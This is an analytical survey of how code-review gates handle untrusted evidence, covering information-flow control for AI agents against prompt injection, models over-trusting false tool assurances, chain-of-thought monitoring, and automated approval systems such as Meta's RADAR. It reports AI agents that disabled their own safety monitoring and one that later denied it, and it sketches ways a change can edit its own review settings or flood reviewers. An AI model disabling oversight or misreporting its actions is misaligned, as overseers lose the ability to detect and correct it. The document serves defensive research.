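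Cecchetti and colleagues found that faulty or malicious code can also pass the stored password to the password checker as the "guess", and the two will match. They prevent this by forbidding programs from endorsing information that its supplier could not have seen. A gate that compares an agent's output with a hidden expected answer has the same weakness if the agent's code can copy that answer, because a match then doesn't show that the agent worked it out.

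### Labels for AI agents

Language models make labels harder to apply because they read trusted instructions and untrusted text together. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) labels the data an agent handles as trusted or untrusted for integrity, and as public or secret for confidentiality. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) treats anything derived even partly from untrusted data as untrusted. One of its policies permits a consequential action only if the agent chose it in a trusted context.

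Under such a policy, one untrusted email can taint everything the agent decides afterwards, a problem known as label creep. *Trident* (2026) addresses it by giving the planning model references to untrusted values instead of the values themselves. Another model reads the content but cannot mark it as trusted. At the start of each new task, the system also treats anything the agent wrote in earlier tasks as untrusted. Otherwise, an attacker's text could enter in one task and return in the next as the agent's own trusted notes.

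Some tasks still require an untrusted value to cross the boundary. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a category from an incoming email and uses it to tag the reply. If the category must come from a small fixed set, the risk of endorsing it may be insignificant. Seip and colleagues argue, however, that a single bit can be enough to steer a planner into a branch that the attacker wants. They are clearly right about safety gates, where the choice between "relevant" and "irrelevant" is a single bit that decides whether the change goes ahead.

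Their own method of endorsement resembles the one-way rule. Suppose a user asks for a Python package that prints coloured text, and the agent finds the name "termcolor" in a forum post. Asking a second model whether this is the right package is unsafe, because an attacker could choose a name worded to persuade the model. Instead, a component without access to the name works out the expected answer from trusted sources, and a fixed procedure compares that answer with the name from the post. An attacker can make the comparison fail, but cannot get a value of their choice accepted.

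With one of the two models tested, attacks succeeded in 46.2 percent of 65 attack tasks against an unprotected agent and in none against the protected one. The protected agent completed 86.2 percent of the legitimate work, compared with 95.4 percent for the unprotected agent. Completion fell much more on a small set of ordinary computer tasks without attacks, from 58.3 to 30.6 percent. Several of those tasks required the agent to act on information it could not verify.

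### How models treat a tool's assurances

These systems enforce the restriction from outside the model. An alternative is to give a capable model all the evidence and trust it to be sceptical where warranted. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested how well that works when language models look for security flaws using a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it.

They used pairs of C and C++ functions from a public dataset called PrimeVul. Each pair consists of a vulnerable function and the same function after its repair. The researchers' analyser listed the risky operations in a function and wrote two kinds of note about them. An assurance names a condition that always holds when the program reaches the operation, and a concern names something that the function does not guarantee. The model then had to judge the function vulnerable or safe. The code and the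 task stayed the same while the notes varied:

| Condition | Notes that the model received | Functions in the main set |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence | None | 374 |
| All true | Every note from the analyser | 374 |
| Relevant, true | Only notes about operations that the repair touched | 189 |
| Irrelevant, true | Only concerns about other operations | 183 |
| False assurance | For vulnerable functions, invented claims that the missing check exists | 83 |
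| False alarm | For repaired functions, invented claims that a check is missing | 97 |

A false assurance might cite line 12 as checking an index when that line contains no check. Reading the function was enough to refute any of the false notes. The main set had 187 pairs, and three more sets, for developing and testing remedies, brought the total to 916. Eleven model configurations from four vendors carried out 16,572 audits.

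True notes hardly helped. Showing all of them raised accuracy by 2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. For the model deepseek-chat, the relevant notes alone raised accuracy by 6 points, which could also be chance, and the irrelevant notes made no difference.

To measure the effect of false notes, Liu and Gao compared them with true notes about the same operations. With false assurances, deepseek-chat detected 64 percent of vulnerable functions, down from 75 percent with true notes. It missed ten functions that it had caught with true notes, and caught one that it had missed. With false alarms, its accuracy on repaired functions rose from 67 to 79 percent. The model looked for the supposedly missing check, found it and cleared the function.

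Before running seven further models, the researchers predicted in writing that false assurances would shift verdicts towards "safe" more than false alarms would shift them towards "vulnerable". The difference between the two shifts averaged 0.16, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.24, and was positive for six of the seven models. The seventh already flagged most functions, and neither kind of false note changed its verdicts much. False assurances significantly reduced detection in four of the seven models, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the eleven configurations.

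The models could often have caught the false assurances. In its audits, deepseek-chat disputed 80 percent of false alarms but only 28 percent of false assurances. When given the claims separately and asked to check each one, it refuted 79 percent of the false alarms and 76 percent of the false assurances. So the main problem seems to be that an assurance leads the model to stop checking. Difficulty may explain some of the gap, since confirming that a check is absent takes more work than finding one that is present. Among 57 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, the model refuted every false alarm for 48 of the repaired functions but every false assurance for only 36 of the vulnerable ones.

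Telling the model to be careful, by rewording assurances as claims to verify, was not a reliable remedy. It raised detection under false assurances from 64 to 82 percent on the main set, but on new functions the gain was only 7 points, from 38 to 45 percent, and could have been chance. A separate step that checked each note against the code and showed the auditing model which claims the code contradicted did better. In a final test on new functions, this step raised deepseek-chat's detection from 54 to 66 percent. For a second model, qwen-plus, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant.

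The study covers only short, isolated functions with invented errors, and a real analyser's mistakes may be harder to refute. But the bias runs in the worst direction for a gate, because the models scrutinise evidence that could at most waste time and accept evidence that could compromise safety.

When deepseek-chat checked true notes, it wrongly refuted 2 percent of the assurances and 45 percent of the concerns. At that rate, a gate that let the checker strike out concerns would lose nearly half of the true ones. Under the one-way rule, the checker may strike out an assurance, but a concern stands until trusted evidence settles it.

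### An agent's account of its own work

An agent that has written a change has usually read files, run commands and abandoned alternatives that don't show in the final code, so its report can contain facts that no scanner would find. But the agent is also under review, and even an honest report can be wrong for the same reason as the change. The author of the registry line forgot that public requests go through the registry, and would leave that fact out of a report too.

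Reports can also be false. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened internal safety monitoring and that one of them later denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Admits Its AI Agents Disabled Internal Safety Alerts* reports that the agents weakened and disabled alerts during two coding tasks, and that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation. OpenAI did not rate the incidents among its most severe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

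Two incidents can't show how often agents give false accounts, but the one-way rule does not depend on that figure. An agent's denial does not change the verdict, though an admission would have been a good reason to investigate. The same applies to the alerts, because once an agent can switch off a monitor, a lack of alerts from that monitor is untrusted evidence too.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a gate might treat this trace as a more candid record than a report written afterwards. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties. A trace is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. A behaviour is monitorable if a monitor that reads the trace or the answer can detect it better than a simple baseline. Evidence that a trace is faithful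 does not establish that a behaviour is monitorable, or the reverse.

One of their two studies looked at models analysing code for vulnerabilities. The researchers altered a pattern in one model's internal activity that was associated with identifying a vulnerability, and the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases. Altering random patterns changed the verdict in between 5 and 11 cases. This is some evidence that the stated reasoning was connected to the answer, but it does not show that the reasoning trace was faithful.

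A jury of three language models then received the code, the trace, the model's answer and the correct answer, but graded only 42 percent of the analyses correctly. Always giving the most common grade would have scored 53 percent. Across the three models under study, the jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. In one case it accepted a confident explanation of a memory overflow that could not happen, because the functions involved all stop reading at the same character. Under a stricter marking scheme, the jury accepted almost nothing.

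In the other study, the models answered factual questions with and without a hint attributed to an authority. A monitor correctly identified which answers had changed, but a rule that used only the final answers did equally well. Seven analyses of the models' internal activity failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the effect. The study did not establish whether the traces were faithful, even though the monitor succeeded.

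A clean trace can justify a pass only if it is faithful and complete and the monitor judges it correctly. A hold requires much less, because a plan in the trace to disable an alert is a reason to investigate whether or not the plan caused anything the agent did.

### Too many alarms

A rule that only ever adds scrutiny could give reviewers more holds than they can read carefully. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert et al., 2026) cites Anthropic as reporting that users approve roughly 93 percent of the permission requests from its coding agent, Claude Code, and pay less attention as requests accumulate. Once people approve requests without reading them, a hold no longer protects anything. An attacker could exploit this without breaking the one-way rule, by raising a hundred false alarms on harmless changes so that a tired reviewer approves the harmful one.

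Labeling fewer things as untrusted partly solves the problem. FLOWSH runs an agent's commands in a sandbox and records which files and network sources each command reads. A command that could have read an untrusted file but did not keeps its trusted label. The system holds file changes in a temporary layer until it has checked them, and it blocks network requests that break the policy. A monitor outside the agent creates the record, so the gate can use it to release work without relying on the agent's own account.

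Kim and colleagues compared FLOWSH with a permissive enclosure that requests approval whenever it cannot guarantee safety. FLOWSH needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task on office-style work and 22.5 times fewer on a benchmark of command-line tasks. The agent's completion rate was lower with FLOWSH, by 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points respectively.

A team can also switch off an untrusted source whose alarms are nearly always false. The verdict then falls back to *g*(*t*), the only part of the gate that offered a guarantee. This differs from letting the evidence for one change dismiss an alarm about that change, because the team is judging the whole source on its record.

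### Honest information

The other complaint is that the rule wastes information, because most authors are honest and most assurances are true. When Liu and Gao removed all assurances from the analyser's notes, deepseek-chat's vulnerability detection rate fell by 10 points in the condition where the notes were true and relevant. Labelling untrusted content can also be wasteful. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that models paraphrase and combine their inputs, which can cause labels to be lost. Treating everything derived from untrusted content as untrusted would be safer but could block much of an agent's useful work.

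The rule restricts only how an assurance affects the verdict, so a reviewer can still use one to decide where to look. The gate can't release a change based on the claim "only the maintenance script uses this entry" or "the request handler reads a different table, defined on line 40," but the second claim may save the reviewer an hour of searching. The reviewer checks line 40, and the gate releases the change because of what the reviewer found. A program can sometimes do this check instead, if the author supplies a proof that a small trusted checker can verify.

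The rule may also discourage candour. If reports can only add scrutiny, an agent trained to get its changes accepted may learn to report nothing. A gate can reduce this incentive by requiring a report with every change, treating a missing one as "unknown", and sending a change with a disclosed doubt to a reviewer instead of failing it. Some incentive remains, because a frank report may still cause a delay that a bland one would avoid.

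Some true assurances will go unused because nobody can check them independently. Seip and colleagues give the example of a request to find and buy a laptop that meets some condition. Often the only information about whether a laptop meets it is the seller's own description. Their agent cannot complete such tasks unless the user confirms the information or the system gives up its guarantee.

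## Reviewing only what a change touches

Extra scrutiny takes reviewers' time, and the most common way to save time is to review only what a change touches. Version-control software makes this easy by producing a diff for each proposed change, which lists the lines the change adds, removes or alters. On GitHub, an author submits the change as a pull request, and reviewers can see the diff before they approve or reject it. In a diff-scoped review, the gate examines the diff, or whatever its evidence links to the diff, and treats the rest of the program as settled.

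Reviewing only what a change touches is a relevance test. Only an unresolved call inside the scope can hold the change, so the method's safety depends on the gate drawing that scope correctly.

### Changed lines, linked code and risk scores

The narrowest scope is the changed lines alone, perhaps with a few lines around them. A gate with this scope works only if a reviewer can judge a line without seeing the code that relies on it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that most earlier attempts at automated review gave a language model little more than the diff. This was fast but often missed how a change interacted with its dependencies. When they let a GPT-5 model read the whole repository and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms.

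In the registry example, the diff shows `"cleanup": delete_records` being added to a table of names and functions. A careful reviewer might notice the word "delete" and ask which code reads the table. The diff doesn't show this, because the change doesn't touch the request handler. The diff is the same in world A, where the line is harmful, and world B, where it is harmless.

A wider scope adds everything that a dependency graph links to the changed lines. The gate then depends on the graph containing every link through which the change could have an effect. The call graph from the example is missing the arrow from the request handler to `delete_records`, so the handler stays out of scope and the gate passes the change.

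A coarser graph, showing which files import which others, would do better here. The handler has to load the registry file before it can read it. If it uses an ordinary import statement, the import graph will bring the handler into scope in world A and leave it out in world B. But programs can load files whose names they compute at runtime, and in that case the import graph has the same kind of gap as the call graph.

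A gate can also compute a risk score from the diff and use it to decide whether a person reads the change. This works only if harmful changes differ from harmless ones in something the score measures. The registry line would probably score low because it is short, adds no logic and comes from an author acting in good faith. A team could force a review by marking the registry as a sensitive file, but that protection would come from the team's knowledge of the program, with the diff supplying only a file name.

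### When a narrow scope is safe

Regression tests check that a change to software has not broken something that used to work. Running all of them after every change can be slow, so programmers use tools that select only the tests whose results the change might affect. Software testing has an exact condition for when it is safe to skip the rest.

Let *P* be the program before the change, *P*′ the program after it, and *T* the full set of tests. In "Analyzing Regression Test Selection Techniques" (1996), Gregg Rothermel and Mary Jean Harrold call a selection *S* safe if it includes every test in *T* that behaves differently on the two versions:

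{*t* ∈ *T* : *P*(*t*) ≠ *P*′(*t*)} ⊆ *S*.

Orso, Shi and Harrold use the same idea of safety in *Scaling Regression Testing to Large Software Systems*. One way to achieve it is to select every test that runs code the change adds, alters or removes. A test that runs none of this code executes the same instructions on both versions, so its old result still holds. This requires everything else that could affect the test to stay the same, including data files, settings, outside libraries and test order.

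A gate can use the same condition. Its scope is safe if it includes every part of the program whose behaviour the change could alter, because the gate's earlier findings about the other parts then remain true.

Safe selection keeps old evidence valid, but it can't supply evidence that nobody has collected. After the registry change, a safe tool would rerun every test of the request handler. Those tests could all pass if nobody has written one that sends a public request named "cleanup".

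### What it costs to allow for reflection

A tool that selects tests by reading the code must determine which code each test can reach. Reflection, where a program picks code by name while running, hides some of that code from the tool, as the registry lookup does. In an earlier study of Java projects, reflection was the only cause of unsafe selection that August Shi and colleagues observed.

Shi, Hadzi-Tanovic and colleagues then tried to repair the problem with five methods that take reflection into account (*Reflection-Aware Static Regression Test Selection*, 2019). Three are purely static, and two combine static analysis with information from running the program. They tested the methods on 1,173 versions of 24 open-source projects and measured the total time, including the analysis, as a share of the time needed to rerun every test.

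| Method | Time compared with rerunning everything | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Static, ignoring reflection | 69.1% | Can miss affected tests |
| Static, allowing for reflection (fastest of three) | 85.8% | Safe in the experiments |
| Combined, slower version | 91.2% | Safer than ignoring reflection |
| Combined, faster version | 75.8% | Can miss affected tests if the order of the tests matters |

Ignoring reflection saved 30.9 percent of testing time, while the fastest purely static method that accounted for it saved 14.2 percent. More than half of the saving therefore came from ignoring a known gap. Shi and colleagues call the results negative. They judged safety only by comparing each selection with that of Ekstazi, a tool that records what tests depend on as they run.

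The faster combined method appears to offer the best tradeoff, with a saving of 24.2 percent. It achieved this saving by using evidence from outside the static analysis, and it still relied on the assumption that the tests don't affect one another.

### Evidence for everything a change may affect

The merge gate in *Assay* applies similar reasoning to evidence in general. It divides a program into modules, which are folders of code, and uses import statements to work out which modules depend on which. If module A imports B and B imports C, then a test result for A also depends on the code in B and C. The gate stores the result with a hash, a short string computed from the contents of all three. When somebody edits C, the hash changes and the result for A becomes stale. An edit's "blast radius" is the set of modules whose hashes change, and above the lowest level of risk the gate requires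 fresh test results for all of them.

In an experiment on five public repositories, researchers treated four randomly chosen modules as edited and counted the results that needed refreshing. Rechecking only the edited modules missed between 23 and 68 percent of the stale results. Following the dependencies meant refreshing 7.9 percent of all results in FastAPI, a web framework for Python, and 81.9 percent in Gin, a much smaller framework for Go. The work saved therefore depends heavily on the program's dependency structure. Even in FastAPI, an edit to the central package reaches 177 of 195 modules.

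The paper proves that a result becomes stale exactly when something it depends on changes, but "depends on" means "is linked to in the import graph". For most languages, the tool finds imports by matching text patterns. The researchers acknowledge that it misses dynamic imports, reflection and generated code, and they recommend that every such graph come with a measure of how many real links it captures. The 23 to 68 percent figures were also computed from this graph, so missing links could not count as misses.

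With an ordinary import statement, *Assay* would bring the request handler into scope and require fresh tests of it. Those tests would pass unless one sent the "cleanup" request. The gate might still catch the problem, because an independent reviewer must also accept the evidence, and a reviewer who has to look at the handler may read the lookup.

### Meta's RADAR

The fullest published account of routing by risk is Meta's *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026). It describes RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which lets some changes into the company's code without a human reviewer. Meta built it because its programmers, helped by AI, were producing more code than colleagues could read. Changes per developer rose 51 percent in a year, and AI agents accounted for more than 80 percent of the rise. The number of significant lines of code per human-submitted change roughly doubled,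 and the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

RADAR first sorts changes by their source. A change from an AI tool or other bot then has to pass three layers:

1. Fixed rules exclude open-source code, code that falls under US financial-reporting law, and anything from an automated source that Meta has not vetted.
2. A machine-learned Diff Risk Score estimates how likely the change is to cause trouble. The change must score below a threshold, stated as a percentile. At the 50th percentile, the safest half of changes qualify.
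3. A language model reads the code and looks for signs of risk. It must be at least 8 out of 10 confident in every part of the change to approve it.

If any of the three layers rejects the change, it goes to a human reviewer. Otherwise it lands (joins the shared code) after a delay in which a person can still stop it. Changes written by people face similar checks with a stricter default threshold, the 5th percentile. One that passes can land immediately and be reviewed later, and if it also passes a second, stricter step, it needs no human review.

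Mechanical edits by fixed scripts skip these layers once people have approved the script. One organisation within Meta set its risk score threshold for bots so loosely that the score hardly filtered anything.

RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them, or 62 percent. When Meta relaxed the threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile, the approval rate rose to 60.31 percent, but the paper doesn't give the earlier rate. Engineers reverted RADAR-reviewed changes one third as often as other changes, and the rate of production incidents was one fiftieth of the rate for other changes.

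### What the one fiftieth means

RADAR selects changes because they look unlikely to cause trouble, so they should do better than the rest even if its reviewer contributes nothing. The paper's figures for the risk score give a sense of how large this effect could be. When the score flags the riskiest 10 percent of changes, it catches 60 percent of those that cause incidents. Suppose 100 of 10,000 changes would cause an incident:

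| | Changes | Cause an incident | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as risky | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 40 | 0.44% |

The incident rate in the second group is less than a thirteenth of the rate in the first, and the sorting alone produced the difference. RADAR is far more selective. It usually accepts at most the safest half of changes, and its other rules exclude sensitive code and unvetted sources. Selection could therefore account for much of the gap between RADAR's changes and the others, although the size of its effect can't be determined from these figures. The researchers say that they did not assign changes at random and that the comparison is not a causal estimate.

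The paper's counting method may also make RADAR look safer than it is. The paper divides reverts and incidents by the number of changes reviewed, 38 percent of which RADAR did not land. If all the counted incidents came from changes that RADAR landed, the rate per landed change would be 1.6 times as high. Assuming the other changes all landed, one fiftieth would then become roughly one thirty-first, which would still be low.

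The claim that relaxing the threshold did not make the system less safe has a larger problem. It relies on revert and incident totals for all 535,000 changes, which combine those approved under the old threshold with those approved under the new one, so a poor record among the newly admitted changes could be hidden by the average. A better test would take changes that score between the 25th and 50th percentiles, send a random half to human reviewers, and compare the two halves.

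Meta may reasonably care more about how low the rate is than about why it is low. If the changes that land without human review cause very few incidents, the policy works, whether because of the selection or the automated reviewer. Judging this requires the number of incidents, but the paper gives only ratios. A loosely worded footnote appears to mean that experts examined every incident and judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them.

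According to the paper, RADAR cut the median time from publishing a change to closing it by "over 330%". No time can fall by more than 100 percent, and the paper contains neither the two medians nor the formula, so the figure needs interpreting. If the human-reviewed median was 330 percent longer than RADAR's, or 4.3 times as long, the cut was about 77 percent. If it was 3.3 times as long, the cut was about 70 percent. The median time that changes spent waiting for and undergoing review fell by 35 percent. Simple changes tend to close faster whoever reviews them, so selection affects both figures.

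### GreenLight, Claude Code and OpenAI

PyTorch, an open-source machine learning library, has adopted a version of RADAR called GreenLight, which lets an AI reviewer approve maintainers' pull requests, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026). When PyTorch (2026) announced the plan in May, it limited these approvals to maintainers who could already approve changes to the files involved. PyTorch said it aimed to speed up changes that were already easy to review, without lowering the project's standards.

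This restriction is useful because it relies on who wrote the diff, which is information from outside the diff. But a trusted maintainer of the registry file could easily have written the registry line while knowing little about the request handler. PyTorch recognises a similar problem in its plans for code ownership and wants rules that do not depend only on which files a change edits.

*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026, written with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt) describes how Anthropic's Claude Code team uses a classifier to assign each pull request zero, one or two human approvers. Changes to some paths always need a person. Before the classifier runs, several AI agents search the change for bugs and others vote on what they find, while a separate review looks for security problems. An open finding from either review blocks the merge. The tests run again on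 the latest version of the code just before the change is merged, and the team releases it gradually so that they can withdraw it quickly.

Four Signals' *OpenAI gave an AI the power to block its own engineers' code* (2026), which summarises an article in The New Stack, reports that every OpenAI engineer's pull request goes through an AI security review that can block the merge without human involvement. In OpenAI's own account from December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues describe a reviewer that leaves comments, and they do not mention blocking.

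Whether an AI reviewer can only block changes or can also approve them matters more than how good it is. The one-way rule lets even an untrusted reviewer block a change, but if the reviewer can also release a change that would otherwise wait for a person, the gate's guarantee depends on what the reviewer misses. Trębacz and colleagues accepted that their reviewer would miss somewhat more in exchange for fewer false alarms, because engineers stop using a noisy tool. That tradeoff is sensible for a tool that advises people, but it makes the tool a poor basis for automatic approval. The researchers warn against treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

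They tested the reviewer on problems that people had already identified, and it found a large share of the serious ones even with a small computing budget. Problems that neither people nor the earlier model had noticed were not in the test set, so the test could not measure how often the reviewer misses them.

### Settings that the change can alter

Teams often keep the rules for a gate's scope in the repository under review. OpenAI's reviewer takes guidance from a file called AGENTS.md, where a team can ask for more or fewer findings. *Assay* keeps its thresholds for how much evidence a change requires in the program's index, a file stored with the code. Storing the rules this way gives them a history and lets everyone see them, but it also means that a change may be able to alter the rules for its own review.

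Suppose a gate reads this invented file:

```
# review-scope.yml, stored with the code
no_human_review:
  - docs/**
  - registry/**          # added line
```

One pull request could add both the last line here and the "cleanup" entry in the registry. If the gate reads the proposed version of the settings, the pull request itself will make the gate skip the registry review, which breaks the one-way rule.

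The gate can prevent this by reading its settings from the protected copy of the code, as they stood before the change. But an author can still split the work into two pull requests. The first only adds the line to the settings file, so it may look harmless and score low. Once that has merged, the second adds the registry entry, and the gate skips it under the settings now in the protected copy. A team therefore has to treat any change to the scope rules as high risk, whatever its size, and have somebody who understands the gate review it.

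Some of what the gate relies on can be kept outside the repository. *Assay* signs each record of evidence with a key held outside it, so an agent that can edit the code cannot forge a record unless it can also read the key. At Meta, a separate policy for each organisation sets the risk threshold and the permitted sources. An organisation can loosen its own limits to land changes faster, so it matters who approves the policy.

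The scope of an approval can also change after it is given. PyTorch's *mergedog* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to carry approved pull requests through the remaining tests. When a maintainer approves a request, the tool trusts the files exactly as they are at that moment and the text visible on the page. It stops if anything later arrives from an untrusted source. Before the model reads the page, the tool also removes text that a reviewer could easily have missed, such as the contents of collapsed sections.

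### When the scope cannot be computed

A gate may be unable to work out its scope, for instance because it cannot find the version the change started from. If it treats an unknown scope as empty, it will review nothing and pass the change.

*Pull Request CI Gating* describes how PostGIS, which adds geographic data to the PostgreSQL database, skips some resource-intensive tests when the edited files cannot affect them. If the gate can't identify the starting version, list the changed files or build the two versions for comparison, it runs the tests. It also runs any set of tests that its rules do not recognise. The project calls this "failing open", which usually means letting things through, but here means running more tests.

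One of its rules deals with weak evidence. Before skipping the tests of upgrades from older versions, the gate compares the functions that the old and new programs offer to other software, using the tool abidiff if it is available. Otherwise, it uses a simpler tool that lists the functions' names but can't show whether their arguments have changed. If that tool finds no difference, the gate runs the upgrade tests anyway, because the arguments might have changed.

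PostGIS also runs the expensive tests when a pull request edits the files that control testing, including the gate's own scripts. These tests examine PostGIS, not the gate's choice of tests, so they don't show that a new rule is right. But after a merge, the project always runs the full set on its main branches. If a bad rule skipped a test that would have failed, the failure should appear then, and the maintainers are told to correct the rule. By then, the harmful change will already be in the shared code, so this arrangement limits how long a false pass lasts but doesn't prevent it. A project can accept that more easily if it tests everything again before a release.

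Skipped jobs still report success, as on GitHub, but the log gives the reason for each skip.

RADAR and *Assay* also have safeguards for problems they can detect. RADAR sends a change to a person if any stage fails, and *Assay* refuses a change if required evidence is missing. Neither safeguard catches a link that is missing from the graph or a danger that doesn't affect the score, because the gate then computes too small a scope without reporting an error.

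### The case for reviewing less

Defenders of diff-scoped review can point out that reviewers don't have time to do more. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Andrew Lamb, a maintainer of the open-source query engine Apache DataFusion, reports that open pull requests rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October. One account opened 12 in under three hours. Lamb used to feel that anyone who had made the effort to contribute deserved a careful review, but giving everyone one became impossible once writing a pull request took much less effort than reviewing it.

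The numbers are larger inside companies. Wang reports that Anthropic's main repository went from about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. Reviewing 30,000 changes at ten minutes each would take 5,000 hours a day, or a full eight-hour day for 625 people. A rule requiring full human review of every change would in practice lead people to approve changes they hadn't really reviewed.

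Some human reviewers may already approve changes without reading them. Vercel's *58 percent of prs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* reports that more than half of the approvals people gave came without a comment. Many of those changes may have needed none, but a reviewer who approved without reading would leave the same record. Vercel introduced automatic approval in stages. An AI agent first labelled changes by risk without affecting anything, then showed its labels to engineers, who could mark them as wrong, and finally approved low-risk changes itself. High-risk changes still need human review.

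The reported results are good, though each allows more than one explanation:

- The Claude Code team more than doubled its merged pull requests between June and September, while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40 percent. If the figures were exactly double and exactly 40 percent, the total number of reverts would still have risen by a fifth. The team changed several parts of its process, so the fall can't be credited to the way it assigns human reviewers.
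- Customer.io, a company that makes marketing software, had no production incidents in its first 500 AI-approved pull requests, and the time to merge fell from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes, according to Bates, in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*. If 0.6 percent of such changes caused incidents, a run of 500 without one would still happen about 5 percent of the time.
- At the software company Intercom, more than 19 percent of pull requests are approved with no human reviewer, as Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports. Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now* gives Intercom's revert rates for its server code as 0.53 percent for changes written by AI and 5.39 percent for those written by people. This compares authors, not reviewers, and people may have kept the harder work.

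Rewind also notes that Intercom's past outages all came from changes that people had approved. This shows that human review can fail, but not that automatic approval is safer. If people approved nearly every change at the time, nearly every outage would have followed a human approval.

Reverts and incidents also measure only harm that somebody has noticed. The registry line could stay in the program for months before anyone sends a public request named "cleanup", and until then it would appear in these figures as a success.

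On balance, the defence succeeds for teams that can accept a small risk and undo mistakes quickly. They can decide that the changes they leave unread cause too little damage to justify the time to review them, and check that judgement against their incident records. The Claude Code team's gradual releases and quick withdrawals make this a reasonable risk for most software. These practices would not help with the registry line, because restoring the old code does not restore deleted customer records. To prevent such harm, a team needs a scope known to be safe or a rule from outside the diff, such as requiring a person to approve every change to the registry.

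Automated reviewers also need to know what to do with a problem just outside the diff. In October 2026 Edward Yang, a PyTorch developer, wrote guidance for Claude after finding it too aggressive as a reviewer. He says the right response depends on the situation, both for problems that already existed in the code and for suspected problems that a reviewer can't confirm from the nearby code alone. His first step, though, is to fix existing problems separately, which keeps small changes from turning into large ones. In the registry example, however, the unresolved call is an existing problem and the new line makes it dangerous, so a reviewer who sets the call aside for later will pass the change.

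## Rules that allow old gaps but no new ones

Many gates automatically set aside existing problems by using a delta rule, which compares findings before and after a change and blocks the change only if it adds new ones. The existing problems that the rule tolerates are its baseline. Teams adopt these rules because old programs have so many findings that blocking every change until somebody had dealt with them all would halt work. Muske and Serebrenik, in *Classification and Ranking of Delta Static Analysis Alarms*, ran a commercial analyser on 32 versions of four C programs, and 95 percent of its 7,546 alarms had already appeared in the previous version.

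A team can apply the same idea to gaps by having the gate record and tolerate the five unresolved calls in the registry program, and abstain only when a change adds a sixth. This seems fair to authors, who did not write the old calls. It would release nearly every harmless change, but it would also release the registry line.

### Counts, fixed lists and shrinking lists

Delta rules work best on violations, so it helps to see them there first. Suppose a policy forbids the code that draws web pages from importing the database code directly. Two old files, `orders` and `profile`, break the policy, and the team tolerates both for now. The gate can compare later scans with this starting point in three ways:

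- A count rule passes a change if the scan shows no more violations than the baseline, which is two here.
- A fixed baseline lists the tolerated violations by name, and the gate blocks any violation that is not on the list.
- A shrinking baseline starts with the same list, but the gate strikes off an entry once somebody has repaired that violation.

Zhang gives a formula for the rules that use names. Let *E* be the set of dependencies that the scanner observed, *P* the set that the policy forbids and *B* the baseline. The new violations are

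*N* = (*E* ∩ *P*) \ *B*.

The intersection *E* ∩ *P* contains the forbidden dependencies in the scan, and "\ *B*" removes the tolerated ones. The gate fails the change if anything remains. With a shrinking baseline, the gate also replaces *B* with *B* ∩ (*E* ∩ *P*) after each pass, which keeps only the entries still in the scan.

Two short histories show how the rules differ. In the first, one change repairs `orders` and adds a violation in a third file, `search`. In the second, someone repairs `orders` and a later change brings the violation back.

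| Change | Violations in the scan | Count rule | Fixed baseline | Shrinking baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap `orders` for `search` | `profile`, `search` | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Repair `orders` | `profile` | Pass | Pass | Pass, and strike off `orders` |
| Restore `orders` later | `orders`, `profile` | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The swap, which Zhang calls compensation, defeats the count rule because the total stays at two. Reintroduction, or restoring an old violation, defeats the fixed baseline because `orders` is still on the list. A count rule whose limit fell after each repair would catch the restored violation but still miss the swap. The rule in *Assay* that the number of tests must not fall also misses swaps, since an author can replace a useful test with an empty one.

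The shrinking rule catches both, provided the scan contains the violations. An incomplete scan can also damage the baseline. If one scan misses `orders`, the gate removes it from the baseline, and after the next accurate scan the gate blocks a change whose author did nothing wrong. Zhang's gate therefore abstains when it cannot rely on the scan, and it updates the baseline only when it passes the change.

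### Zhang's 480 scenarios

Zhang tested the rules on constructed changes to three projects. He took 20 source files from each and applied eight kinds of change to every file, which gave 480 scenarios with known correct verdicts.

| Rule or tool | Correct verdicts out of 480 |
|---|---|
| Shrinking baseline | 480 |
| Shrinking baseline without the evidence check | 480 |
| dependency-cruiser, an existing tool | 480 |
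| Fixed baseline | 420 |
| Shrinking baseline with a weakened scanner | 420 |
| Count rule | 360 |

The fixed baseline failed on one of the eight kinds of change and the count rule on two. The pattern was the same in a smaller experiment with five kinds of change and 40 scenarios. When every rule received the same graph, the shrinking baseline was right in all 40, the fixed baseline in 32 and the count rule in 24. These scores are what we would expect if the fixed baseline misses every restored violation and the count rule misses those and every swap.

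Zhang does not present the shrinking rule as new. ArchUnit, which checks the structure of Java programs, already shrinks its list of stored violations as people fix them, and dependency-cruiser, which does similar work for JavaScript, has a mode that only removes entries. The tie with dependency-cruiser means a team can get this behaviour from an existing tool.

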